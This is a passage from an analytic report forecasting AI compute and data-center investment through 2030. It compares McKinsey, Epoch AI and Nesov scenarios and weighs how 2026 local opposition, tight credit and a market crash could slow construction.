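| Constrained demand | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion |

In the low case, supply chain problems, technological disruption and geopolitical uncertainty limit investment, but the case doesn't include a credit crisis or a market crash. McKinsey's two main uncertainties about demand are whether businesses get real value from AI and whether more efficient models reduce the need for compute. McKinsey thinks developers would probably use most efficiency gains for more experiments and training, so it doesn't rely on efficiency to reduce demand.

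Companies have already spent a large part of the $3.7 trillion in McKinsey's low case. Gartner's figures imply about $500 billion in 2025 and nearly $1 trillion in 2026, which leaves $2.2 trillion for the next four years. In 2025 McKinsey described this case as constrained growth, but it would now require a bust, with spending averaging $550 billion a year, 45% below the 2026 level. At that rate the stock would reach about 400 in 2030, lower than in the halving scenario.

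McKinsey's other two cases also look lower now than when they were published. The middle case leaves about $925 billion a year, slightly less than companies spent in 2026. The accelerated case leaves $6.4 trillion, close to the $6 trillion that Gartner expects. These comparisons are approximate because McKinsey includes some power generation and transmission, which Gartner may not count, but they are a good reason to check a low case's publication date before using it.

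Epoch AI reached a low forecast in 2025 without assuming that anything goes wrong. Its argument has three steps:

1. Returns on AI are uncertain and the sums are huge, so investors prefer to increase compute about tenfold, see what it earns and then decide on the next increase.
2. Each increase takes longer to carry out. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a very large data center takes two to three years, and the largest plans need new chip factories.
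3. Investors therefore wait longer for each result, by about an extra year for every tenfold increase, and growth slows.

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, a stock that was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in five years, by about 2030. With longer lead times, it would take ten years, until about 2035.

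If growth in the world's stock slowed in the same proportion, the stock would reach 484 in 2030, the level the trend gives for 2028. That is a little below the halving scenario, even though this case assumes no slump. But the argument is about one developer building ever larger projects, and the world's stock can also grow because more companies build at the same time.

The evidence since then has gone against a quick slowdown. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. OpenAI internally forecast data center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. Investors evidently didn't wait for one round of spending to pay off before they funded the next. The autumn credit squeeze may have made them more willing to wait. Epoch AI also acknowledged that lead times might grow more slowly than it estimated.

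Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* assumes that funding reaches a ceiling. OpenAI's 2026 system in Abilene, Texas, costs $22 billion to $28 billion, and the cost of the largest training system was rising about 2.35x a year. Nesov considers a $140 billion system in 2028 borderline plausible. At the same growth rate, the largest system in 2030 would cost about $770 billion, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

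If spending stays on the 2.2x trend through 2028 and then stops growing, the world's stock reaches about 1,370 in 2030, which is 42% below the trend but above the supply-limited baseline of 1,200. Nesov's slowdown therefore comes too late to reduce the stock much by 2030, but it would matter far more in the following decade.

Some readers of the essay thought growth would exceed 1.4x a year. One calculated it from the supply side, multiplying 1.3x for chip production by 1.2x for better hardware to get 1.56x. If additions grew at that rate after 2028, the stock would reach about 1,540.

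Another reader expected AI progress to slow two or three years after compute growth does, because developers would take time to make full use of the systems they already had. A downturn in 2028 could therefore have little visible effect on AI models until 2030 or later.

### When local opposition looks like weak demand

Construction starts and chip orders can fall even if demand for AI does not. In the United States, many communities are trying to stop data centers just as financing has become harder to get. Both problems would reduce additions to the stock, and someone who looked only at construction or chip sales could easily blame weak demand.

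The November 2026 elections made opposition to data centers much more important for forecasts. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters in ten states backed restrictions, with electricity costs and local control among their concerns. MacCarthy and Klaus report that data centers lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They also cite an estimate that 41% of planned US capacity is in states that back a pause.

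State governments have not yet gone as far as voters. Brookings describes an order in New York that pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers using at least 50 megawatts. Maine's legislature voted to stop issuing permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support. Texas could matter more than either state because companies plan so much capacity there. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's new senator wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers, which would make building more expensive but not prevent it.

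A rough calculation gives an upper limit for the effect of state pauses. About 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022. If that share continued and every state backing a pause blocked all its planned capacity, the world's additions would fall by about 30%. Large data centers take about two years to build, so the drop would begin around 2029. On the slowdown path, additions in 2029 would be 172 instead of 244, and the stock would end 2030 at about 800 instead of 983.

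The actual loss would almost certainly be smaller. A one-year pause mostly delays projects, and companies can move some of them to friendlier states or abroad. Europe 2031 lists nearly 24 GW of very large planned sites in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, although it describes such projects as more likely to fail than those in the United States or Europe.

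Prices can help distinguish weak demand from a shortage of sites.

| What to watch | If demand is weak | If communities block sites |
|---|---|---|
| New construction | Falls | Falls |
| Orders for new chips | Fall | Fall |
| Rents for chips already running | Fall | Rise |
| Price of a site with permits and power | Falls | Rises |
| Delivered chips waiting for power | Become fewer | Become more numerous at first |

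Tight credit also reduces construction and chip orders while rents stay high. Site prices may help identify tight credit as the cause, since builders who can't borrow would have to sell their sites.

Most evidence from 2026 suggests that demand was not weak. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, summarizes research from August that found demand and construction still accelerating while power, labor and local opposition increasingly limited what companies could build. Rents for older chips were rising in the autumn, as they would if there were too few sites. 中财网 reports that projects in many places had fallen behind schedule because of problems with power supply and suppliers, and delays in getting finished sites running. The main evidence for weak demand is the fall in rents for new chips in November.

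Bloomberg Intelligence mainly blamed financing, permits and construction for its lower forecast, but it didn't cleanly separate these causes from demand. According to 何, the firm's Mandeep Singh told reporters that faster-growing demand, early contracts for power and customers, and busy financial markets had all supported expansion until the middle of 2026, and that nearly all of these conditions then weakened.

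People also disagreed about what caused the stock market crash in November. President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory, and some investors feared stricter regulation. MacCarthy and Klaus reply that AI shares were already falling in October, after Gartner's warning, so the election can't have started the decline, though it could still have made it worse.

Opposition could also make a later slump milder. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom MacCarthy and Klaus quote, thinks that if AI companies are planning far more data centers than customers can pay for, opposition "might save them from themselves." In that case, a blocked site would reduce the stock in 2029 but also leave less surplus capacity to depress rents and discourage new orders. Adding the losses from opposition to those from a credit squeeze could count some projects twice, since a project that can't get a loan adds no compute even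 if it gets its permit.
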